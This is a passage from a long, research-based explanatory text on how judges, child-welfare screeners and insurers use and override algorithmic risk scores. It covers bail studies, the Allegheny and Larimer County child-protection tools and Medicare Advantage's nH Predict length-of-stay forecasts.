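No researcher can complete the table above for a real bail court. If a judge releases a man whom the formula would have jailed, his later behaviour shows whether the judge or the formula was right, but if she jails a man whom the formula would have released, nobody finds out what he would have done. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are recorded only for people who were in a position to produce them.

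The missing outcomes also make the observed ones misleading. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants who have the same risk score, and nine of the 60 (15%) miss court or get arrested. If she chose well, the 40 she jailed were riskier, and perhaps 16 of them would have missed court or been arrested if released. The true rate for that score would then be 25%, but anyone who looked only at the released defendants would put it at 15% and think the formula too harsh.

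Angelova and colleagues worked out the best and worst cases in their data by assuming first that every jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and then that none would have. The share of judges who did worse than the formula could lie anywhere from 0% to 98%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Courts that assign cases more or less at random allow a better answer. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 60 judges rotated through day and night shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place could come before any of several judges. Suppose one judge releases 75% of her defendants and a colleague with a similar mix of cases releases 95%. The colleague's records show how nearly all defendants behave when released, including most of those the stricter judge would have jailed.

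The researchers used these differences in three steps:

1. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates how often defendants would misbehave if judges released everyone. It came to 14.7%.
2. They repeated this for only those defendants whose scores fell at or below a given cut-off, because these are the people the formula would release. For the 84.5% of defendants whom it actually recommended for release, the estimate was 13.8%.
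3. They did the same at many cut-offs, which gave the formula's misconduct rate at almost any release rate a judge might choose.

The weak point is that the line extends beyond the data. The extension is fairly short here because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers let the line curve, the 14.7% estimate fell to 13.5%, and their main results stayed much the same.

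### New York: a model against the judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues started this line of research with *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. The model combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, and was much more complex than the points tables most courts use. To deal with selective labels, they took defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour after release was on record. They used the model to select which of these defendants to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, then compared the outcomes with those in the stricter judge's own cases.

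In one simulation, following the model's ranking cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to about 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missed court dates, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

These figures come from a simulation in which the model replaced the judges. No judge had used the model, so the figures don't show what would happen if judges received its predictions as advice. In the 2017 working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was that judges reacted to details of a case that had little to do with risk, treating noise as a signal.

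A judge could object that she knew something the data omitted, or weighed the errors differently. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asks when a pattern of decisions must contain mistakes even if such objections are allowed. Rambachan points out that researchers know neither a decision-maker's preferences nor her information, so almost any single decision can be defended after the fact.

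A pattern of decisions is harder to defend than a single one. Suppose 40% of the defendants in their twenties whom a judge releases miss court. She also jails defendants in their forties, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 25% of them would have missed court if released. If she were releasing everyone below some level of risk and jailing everyone above it, the people she released could not be riskier on average than the people she jailed. Private information can't explain the difference, because using it well would have made the released group safer. She is making a systematic mistake, unless she has a reason to treat needless detention as worse for the young than for the middle-aged.

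The test works only if the researcher can name some characteristics that should affect a judge's forecast but not her view of how bad each outcome would be. Rambachan applied it to New York's bail judges and found that a substantial fraction of them systematically misjudged the risk that defendants would miss court dates. So at least some of the gap that Kleinberg and colleagues found seems to come from bad forecasting rather than different values.

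### Sixty-two judges with a formula in front of them

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had a risk score when they decided, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city used a simple formula that added up points for facts such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges, and converted the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The formula recommended detention when the score for new arrests was 6, which was the case for about 16% of defendants.

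Judges could override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They still paid some attention to the recommendations, since the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

To separate a judge's forecasts from her values, the researchers compared her with the formula at her own release rate. If she released 90% of defendants, the researchers set the formula's cut-off to release 90% too, then compared the misconduct rates of the two released groups. A judge who overrides the formula only because she prefers to release more people will still release defendants in the formula's order, starting with the safest, so her misconduct rate will equal the formula's. Any difference between the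 two rates therefore comes from how she ranks defendants.

On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than under the formula's. The researchers estimate that following the formula's ranking at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 episodes of misconduct a year. Around 90% of judges did worse than the formula, a figure Angelova and colleagues also report in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

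Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than random selection. If defendants had been released at random, the misconduct rate among them would have been 14.7%. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. These rates imply that about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released, a lower rate than among those the judges let out.

That 9% is a rough figure, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would move it by about six points. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be under half. The finding that most judges did worse than the formula is much firmer. The share who did so stayed at 87% or more when the researchers extended their lines less far. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the most serious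 crimes.

At its own cut-off, the formula would have released people with a misconduct rate of 13.8%, only about one percentage point lower than if people had been released at random. Judges did worse than the formula mainly because their overrides were harmful, and a court shouldn't take that as proof that the formula could predict much about any one defendant.

### What the better judges did

About 10% of judges did better than the formula. Chance alone doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges whose misconduct rate was one point above the formula's in the earlier half averaged 0.69 points above it in the later half.

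The researchers then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The two groups overrode the formula about equally often, at the same parts of the risk scale, and treated the facts in the formula in almost the same way. They didn't differ significantly in experience, sex, race, party or legal training. The one clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

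Private information separated the stronger judges from the weaker ones. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group, using only the facts available to the formula. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the formula. The weaker judges did worse than the model trained to imitate them, while the stronger judges did better than theirs, so the stronger judges must have been adding something useful that wasn't in the recorded facts.

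The city is a good place to see what that something was, because judges there usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. The hearing took less than five minutes, by video, and the prosecutor almost never attended. The report contained a few facts that the formula ignored, including the defendant's address, a fuller account of the charge and any warnings from the pretrial officer. Weaker judges were more reluctant than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained an officer's warning, which did predict misconduct.

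Weaker judges also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for people with the same score. Stronger judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race. Because the survey covered so few judges, its results are only suggestive.

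The difference between weaker and stronger judges was clearest after they handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime while out on bail. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the arrest gave the judge almost no information about the next defendant. Even so, weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges hardly changed theirs. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants stayed about the same.

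A court would struggle to limit overrides to the best 10% of judges. The researchers say their estimates are generally too noisy to identify individual judges reliably, and a judge's experience or party would not help a court find the best ones. Adding the useful facts to the formula looks more practical, as does telling judges what happened to the people they released. A court could also refuse to accept a missing phone number as a reason for an override, which would do little harm to the stronger judges' decisions.

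### The Dane County trial

The most direct way to learn whether a risk score helps a judge is to show it to her in some cases and withhold it in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, using something like a coin flip to decide when the judge saw the score. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, a national points table that uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal record. It rates the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A county grid then turns those ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or for a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go home without paying anything.

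Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in roughly 70% of cases. Seeing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. It did not detectably change how often the judge erred, either by setting needless bail or by releasing people whom the police then rearrested.

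Random assignment solves the problem of selective labels in this comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the printout and 1,000 without, and in each group the same unknown number of people, say 750, would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released 600 of those 750 without the printout and 620 with it, the printout spared 20 people needless bail. The researchers can count the 600 and the 620, and the unknown 750 cancels out when they subtract.

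They also asked how the tool would have done alone. The tool never decided by itself in the trial, so they could only calculate a range of possible answers. The range was narrow enough to be useful because in most disagreements the tool recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, whose later behaviour was then on record. On this evidence, the tool would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. The two did not clearly differ in how often they would release someone who was then arrested again.

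Whether that makes the tool worse depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found clear evidence that the judge did better only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone whom the police arrest again. At that ratio, a court should demand bail only from people whose risk of a new arrest is above 64%, which is far more lenient than most courts are. If the two errors are equally bad, or the new arrest is worse, the trial data don't show whether the judge or the tool did better. The researchers found no clear evidence that the tool did better at any ratio they tested.

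The researchers found that the printout might be worth giving to the judge only when both risk ratings were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Providing it in just those cases would lower her overall error rate by only about one percentage point. They also had Llama 3, an open-weight language model, make the decisions from the same inputs. It too was harsher than the judge, but it is an older model and had only a handful of facts, so the result is weak evidence of what the systems of 2026 could do with a full case file.

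In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report on 2,262 arrests in the trial, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the judge had the printout. The earlier debate over sentencing would lead a court to value this consistency. They found no significant change in days spent in jail, missed court dates, new arrests or racial disparities, and warned that they had only about a fifth of the information they would eventually have.

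### Why the studies point different ways

The two courts asked different things of their judges, and the researchers compared them with the formulas in different ways.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Points table developed and updated on local defendants | National points table with a county grid |
| What the judge had | A written report, usually read before a short video hearing | The defendant in court and a lawyer for each side |
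| Decision studied | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |
| Formula's cut-off | Moved to match each judge's release rate | Left where the county had set it |

The last row may matter most. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers adjusted the formula until it was as lenient as each judge, so they were comparing how well the formula and the judge ranked defendants. In Dane County, they tested the recommendations without adjusting them, and those were harsher than the judge. A harsher cut-off will produce more needless bail even if the scores behind it are excellent. The tool would probably have looked better if the county had moved its cut-off to match the judge's habits. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against automating that grid, but weaker evidence that the judge could rank defendants better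 than the score.

The judge in Dane County also had more information. According to Greiner and colleagues, an assistant from the public defender's office tried to interview new arrestees each morning about their family, job and time in the county. The defence lawyer could raise these points at a hearing of three to seven minutes, and the prosecutor could answer them. That is still very quick, but a judge is more likely to learn about a broken leg this way than from a phone number on a form.

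Wisconsin law limits the amount of bail to what is necessary to make the defendant return to court, and leaves protecting the public to other conditions. But in their main Dane County results, the researchers score the judge on new arrests, which the bail amount was not supposed to prevent. This mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the results, since the tool also set more needless bail on the other outcomes they examined. Cash bail also differs from detention, because some defendants pay it and go home.

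The two findings are more compatible than they seem. The trial mainly shows that a judge with the printout did about as well as the same judge without it. The mid-Atlantic study shows that most judges with a score did worse than the score would have done alone. Both could be true in one courthouse if judges mostly ignore good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the general point that a tool may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions. They conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

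The trial has the stronger design for its question, but it is small. Its estimate of the change in agreement had a standard error of two points, so it could easily fail to detect a gain or loss in accuracy of two or three points, about the size of the effect in the mid-Atlantic city. Until somebody runs a larger trial, a court has fairly good evidence that it shouldn't trust overrides merely because a human made them, but much less evidence about which formula, if any, its judges should have to follow.

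### Recommendations as cover

A judge may follow a recommendation to protect herself from blame rather than to inform her decision. Like a parole board member, she risks blame for a release that goes wrong but hardly ever for a needless detention, because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. These missing outcomes make research difficult and also give her a reason to be too cautious.

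In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a lenient recommendation in some cases and none in others. Albright compared defendants with the same level of risk to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges can deflect blame for a release that goes wrong by saying they followed the tool's advice.

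Suppose the public would treat misconduct as twice as bad as needless detention, so that judges should jail people whose risk is above one-third. A judge who fears bad press may treat misconduct as four times as bad, and then she will jail anyone above 20%, including a man whose risk she puts at 25%. If a printout recommends release and she expects the recommendation to reduce the blame she would face, she may return to the public's ratio and release him, even though her forecast is still 25%.

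Albright's evidence fits this account, but it can't show why the judges acted as they did. They may also have read the recommendation as a signal of what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to agree. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city retreated after someone else's release had gone badly wrong, and that too could reflect fear of blame as much as a mistake about risk.

Following a tool's recommendation can protect a judge from blame, which is useful when judges are too cautious and the recommendation is sound. But a recommendation to detain offers the same protection, so a judge may follow it even when she is sure it is wrong. A court that wants judges to override the tool when they think it is wrong has to protect a judge who gave good reasons for a release that turned out badly. It also has to say who set the tool's cut-off for recommending release, because a judge who followed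 the tool will name it when a victim's family asks why the man was free.

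## Child-protection hotlines, where staff can overrule a risk score

A bail judge who reads a written report often has little more information about a defendant than the formula uses. The person who answers a child-protection hotline has just heard a caller describe what is happening to a child, and the formula may leave that description out. She has to decide whether to send an investigator to the family's home. Someone may go on hurting the child if she sends nobody, but an unnecessary visit is intrusive and frightening for the family.

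Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have received a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool was the first of its kind in child welfare, and several research teams have studied when staff overrule it.

### From the phone call to the default

The county's Department of Human Services sets out the procedure in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). It works roughly like this:

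1. A caller reports a concern. The screener writes down the allegation and the names of the children, the alleged perpetrators and other people in the household.
2. State law decides whether she has a choice. The county must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, but it may dismiss reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. This second group makes up about 82% of reports, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).
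3. She looks up the household in the county's data warehouse, which holds records on child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health.
4. The tool uses hundreds of facts from those records to estimate how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. It turns the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.
5. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and investigation becomes the default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the default is no investigation. In all other cases she sees the number and has no default.
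6. An intake supervisor can override either default, and supervisors regularly do.

The same score therefore sets a default for some families and is only information for others. The age limits add a value judgement that isn't in the formula. A family with a toddler never gets the low-risk default, however low its score, presumably because a mistake about a toddler could be much worse.

Staff could always read the records, but they make more than 80 of these decisions a day. The county reports that before 2016 staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those figures use the tool's own scores to define risk, so they show that staff decisions differed from the scores but not which were right.

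### When the screen showed the wrong score

After the launch, the county discovered a software fault. Some database queries had returned zero for families that did have a record, so the tool had sometimes displayed a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as an accidental experiment. They compared the displayed and correct scores for 11,802 reports in which staff had a score and could choose whether to investigate. Most of the errors were small. At that time, a removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a screener could still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval.

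| Score on the screen | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" investigation | Any | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | Below the mandatory level | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | As shown, or lower | Around 30% |

Staff investigated families with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether that score was correct, so they were not simply following the score. The investigators' findings also suggest that staff had noticed real problems. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

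Staff were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. This difference may be sensible under the override test from the bail cases, because missing a child in danger is usually far worse than making a needless visit. The 57% figure also looks worse than it is, because a family that should have scored 16 may well have needed a visit anyway.

The fault had corrupted the tool's inputs but not the records staff could open themselves, and staff had also heard the allegation. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a machine's error when they have their own access to the facts, but much weaker evidence that they can spot a bad forecast when the software works correctly.

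These screeners had also learned to make decisions before there was a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced staff followed the score more closely than colleagues who had worked without it. Closer agreement isn't necessarily a mistake, but the next software fault may come when no one on the staff has ever done the job unaided. Turnover is high, and *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* cites an average of less than two years in the post for American child-welfare caseworkers.

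### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

Nobody has a full record of which children suffer abuse, so the tool's designers had to predict something the county does record and hope that it tracks harm closely enough. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that outcome because people report families for many reasons besides serious abuse. Removal from home is a stronger sign of danger because a judge has to order it, but it still partly measures what the agency chose to do.

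Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 children whose families are known to the agency, and ten children in each are in serious danger. The agency watches the first neighbourhood closely and removes eight of the ten. In the second it finds and removes only four. A formula trained on these records will rate children in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although the danger is the same. If the agency then sends more investigators there, the next set of records will seem to confirm the difference.

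Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with Colorado's office for parents' legal representation, calls this a feedback loop in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (2023). In her view, the tools disguise human bias by passing it through a calculation that only looks neutral. The selective labels problem from the bail studies also arises here, because the agency is very unlikely to remove a child from a home that nobody has visited.

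The best reply to this objection is to test the score against an outcome that the agency doesn't control. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did this for a similar tool in Colorado, using hospital records that the tool's designers had never seen. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds doctors associate with abuse and neglect, and this held across the main racial, sex and income groups. The score therefore contains real information about harm. But a score can rise with danger in every group and still overstate the danger for one of them, so this finding is only a partial reply.

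The county's descriptions of the tool have become less careful about the difference between involvement in child welfare and harm. An older version of its web page said the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare". Allegheny County DHS's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says it estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Unless the county has changed what the tool predicts since its 2024 paper, the new wording overstates what it predicts.

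### Black and white families

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and the team reran the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected shares of children the county investigated, or would have investigated if the tool had decided alone, in cases where staff had a choice.

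| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, every "high" score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| "Mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Staff kept the gap between Black and white children far below what the tool alone would have produced, but they hardly reduced the gap that existed before. Some of the difference between the tool and staff may come from the tool's harsher cut-off. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58% of all the children, while staff investigated about 47% of the Black and white children together. The cut-off probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the tool's gap is wider than the staff's even among the 26% of children with mandatory scores.

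The workers' reasons mostly concern the allegation. In interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, summarised by Allegheny County DHS, screeners said they used the details of a call to form an explanation of the family's trouble, then judged the score against it. They did not know which facts the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

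Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, gave similar reasons. Wildeman and three co-authors studied transcripts of case discussions there (2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). Staff paid attention to very high or very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they departed from a score, they said it relied too heavily on the past and didn't account for context. A worker might, for example, discount a mother's ten-year-old drug conviction because she has since recovered. Discounting old records would narrow the racial gap if Black families tend to have longer records, but we can't tell from the Allegheny figures whether it did.

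A narrower gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since that depends on which children were in danger. Cheng's team tried to measure accuracy by checking decisions against later removals. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff did better than the tool, at 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that it was unclear which was more accurate, and pointed out that staff were not trying to predict removals.

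The county argues that the tool has reduced racial disparities, and cites a study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan. They estimated that the gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. The county calls this study independent, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the tool's design. A Stanford evaluation that the county commissioned found that the overall gap in investigations shrank by about a third, but the change was not statistically significant. Both studies look at later versions of the tool than Cheng's team did, so the tool may have improved. Its effect is also hard to separate from other changes. In the Stanford evaluation, the share of investigated children who went on to receive services fell by 20% where staff used the tool, and by 18.4% among abuse reports, where the tool played no part.

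### The randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided that problem by randomising which families' scores staff could see. The trial ran in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. After hearing the caller's account, they could look up a score that estimated the chance of foster care within two years, but only for households in one group. The software withheld the score for the other group. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

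The score summarised past records and did not use the current allegation. On the accuracy measure described earlier for sentencing tools, it ranked about 76% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the best of those tools. It set no default decision, and staff were free to ignore it. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. A difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect, so the injury result alone is only suggestive. An index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that would occur just under 5% of the time if the tool had no effect. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. All six moved in the same direction,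 which adds some confidence. The trial was too small to reveal much about removals from home.

Staff investigated about as many families as before, but they reached more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did not do this by following the score, since they were no more likely than before to investigate families with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that their choices improved because the score already summarized the family's history, so the teams talked more about who was living in the home and what had recently changed.

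A high score can also be a poor reason for another visit. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of serious harm and a visit would reduce it to 38%, perhaps because a caseworker already sees the family every week. Another child has a 15% risk that a visit would reduce to 5%. The second visit would reduce risk by five times as much, but ranking children by risk would send the investigator to the first child. In the trial county, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year.

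Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. The trial could not test this directly, because the law did not allow the tool to make the decisions. Grimon and Mills also found that the tool sharply reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, but that result is uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children.

How often people agree with a tool is a poor measure of whether it helps them. In the Larimer County trial, staff did not move towards the score at all, and children still seem to have benefited. In Dane County, the judge's bail decisions barely moved towards the recommendations when she saw the printout, but that does not show the printout was useless.

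Other places may not get the same benefit. Eiermann (2024) compared more than a million investigations across 121 American counties and found that adopting such tools did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment. Confirmations fell for Black and Hispanic children but rose for poorer ones, and the effects varied between counties. This study is less rigorous than a randomised trial but covers far more places, and probably few of them held daily team meetings as Larimer did.

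### Disability records and the federal inquiry

Allegheny's data warehouse has the most data on people who use public services. A parent who sees a therapist through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, may have a record there, while one who pays privately does not. Critics argue that this penalises poor and disabled parents. Putnam-Hornstein told the ABA Journal that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or computer, considers parents' mental health and drug use. In its defence, the county said that disability-related data "is predictive of the outcomes", according to Reason's *Child Welfare Algorithm May Unfairly Target Disabled Parents, Complaints to DOJ Allege* (2023).

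That defence is weak when the predicted outcome is the agency's own action. If caseworkers once removed disabled parents' children too readily, disability would predict removal for that reason. The Colorado trial does not settle the matter either, because the designers of that tool left disability out.

Families such as Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, turned the dispute into a federal one. In 2021 they took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital because she was not feeding properly, and the county took her into custody. Their lawyer says a caseworker later told them that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. The county maintains that caseworkers never see the score. If the lawyer's account is right, either someone saw the score who was not supposed to or the caseworker was guessing. Neither would show that the tool caused the removal, because its official role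 ends when staff decide whether to investigate.

Several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool by January 2023, some with encouragement from Justice Department lawyers, according to an Associated Press report carried that month by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023). The Hackneys' lawyer says that the department opened an investigation the following month, but the department declined to comment. The inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), in *The Number That Knocks*, an advocacy newsletter critical of these tools. Allegheny still uses its tool, and the newsletter reports that by July 2026 the federal government was offering $6 million for states and tribes to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare.

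A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told the ABA Journal that the organisation knows of no agency that tells parents their score. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could see his. When Allegheny's software misread a family's records, the family had no way to notice, and only the staff who overrode the result could correct it.

### Rationing overrides

If staff override too often, an agency could give each person a fixed number of overrides and let them choose which cases to use them on. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how someone should use such a budget. Its example is homelessness services, where the default gives a scarce housing place to the most vulnerable household, but a caseworker may see that another household would benefit more. The paper assumes the limit already exists, because places run out and managers monitor staff, but an agency could also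 set one deliberately.

Let V(t, k) be the total benefit a worker can expect with t cases and k overrides left. If she uses an override now, she carries V(t − 1, k − 1) into the remaining cases, and if she saves it she carries V(t − 1, k). She should therefore use it only when the gain in the present case is at least

V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1).

Suppose she has three cases and one override. Half the time the default is right and an override gains nothing. Otherwise it gains 4 or 16 units of benefit, with equal probability. In the last case she should use the override for any gain. Saving it for that case is worth 5 on average, so in the second case she should refuse a gain of 4 and accept one of 16. Saving it for the last two cases is worth 7.75 on average, so in the first case she should use it only for a gain above 7.75.

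The threshold depends on how much the gains from overriding vary between cases. If most overrides help a little and a few prevent a disaster, she should save her overrides for the potential disasters. If all of them help about equally, she has less reason to wait. Doubling every gain also doubles the threshold, so she would still override the same cases. In records from St. Louis, caseworkers overrode more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, which could mean that they were using up a limited allowance of overrides. Pokharel and colleagues accept that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.

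A budget would discourage overrides based on vague impressions, which caused much of the harm in the bail courts. But the model assumes that the worker knows how much good each override would do. A limit makes her more selective but doesn't improve her judgement. If she relies on the wrong signs, she will use all her overrides on cases that show them.

A strict limit on overrides is also a bad fit for child protection. A worker who has used her last override on Thursday may take a call on Friday about a child in obvious danger whose family has a low score. A software fault produces many wrong scores at once, so staff would run out of overrides when they needed them most. Allegheny requires a supervisor's approval, which makes overriding a score harder but still possible. The county also plans to tell screeners which kinds of override have tended to improve decisions and which have made them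 worse, which they would not learn from a limit alone.

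## Health insurance, where a predicted length of care meets the doctor's judgement

A health insurer can save thousands of dollars if a forecast leads it to stop paying for a patient's care too early, whereas a child-protection agency has little to gain from a wrong score.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of them now get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, but the government pays it a fixed monthly sum for each member, so it keeps more of the money when members use less care. Much of the dispute concerns skilled nursing facilities, where patients get nursing care and physical therapy after leaving hospital. Traditional Medicare paid $16,000 on average for such a stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization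 Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

### From similar patients to a last day of payment

nH Predict is a forecasting tool from naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. The health news outlet STAT has reported that staff enter facts such as the patient's age, living situation and physical function. The tool compares her with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), a newsletter critical of insurers.

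Payment can follow the forecast closely, as one patient's case shows. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a naviHealth document for someone who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The document projected 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". The patient's attorney says naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

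An estimate becomes the default end date for payment through ordinary office procedure. A coordinator gives the family a target date, and reviewers check the facility's notes as it approaches. The insurer then sends a notice that payment will stop, often within two days. The patient can appeal, go home, or pay to stay, which cost more than $300 a day in Wisconsin in 2023. Payment stops unless the patient wins an appeal.

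Gloria Bent described this from the family's side in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-144*. Her husband Gary could not walk after brain surgery, and he entered a nursing facility on 14 June 2022. A naviHealth coordinator told her that he would leave on 4 July. The facility's staff had not yet evaluated him, so the date could not have been based on their assessment. She won two appeals and lost a third, and he went home on 7 August. The next morning he was back in hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis. Her testimony doesn't establish that nH Predict produced the July date, or that going home caused his illness.

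### Why an average makes a poor limit

Suppose similar patients need 16 days of care on average, with needs spread evenly between 8 and 24 days. If the insurer pays for at most 16 days, half the patients lose care they need, an average of four days each. The forecast of 16 days was correct as an average, but it didn't show how many days the insurer should cover. To cover nine in ten patients fully, the insurer would have to pay for up to about 22 days.

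A few patients may also need much longer care than the rest. If nine patients need 12 days each and a tenth needs 52, the average is still 16. A 16-day limit is too short for only one patient, but she loses 36 days and is probably the sickest of the ten.

A forecast made at admission also goes out of date. By day 16, a therapist knows whether the patient can climb stairs or get from her bed to a chair. In the first example, patients who still need care on day 16 need another four days on average. The original average of 16 days includes patients who recovered quickly and went home, so it isn't evidence that those who remain are ready to leave. The average is a reasonable starting point before anyone has examined the patient, but it is weak evidence once therapists have treated her for two weeks.

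Past stays are also an imperfect record of what patients needed. Some people left because their insurer stopped paying. If a company keeps updating its database with stays that its own tool has shortened, the forecasts will get shorter even though patients recover no faster. The child-protection scores had a similar problem, since they predicted removals that the agency itself had sought.

### When staff have to match the forecast

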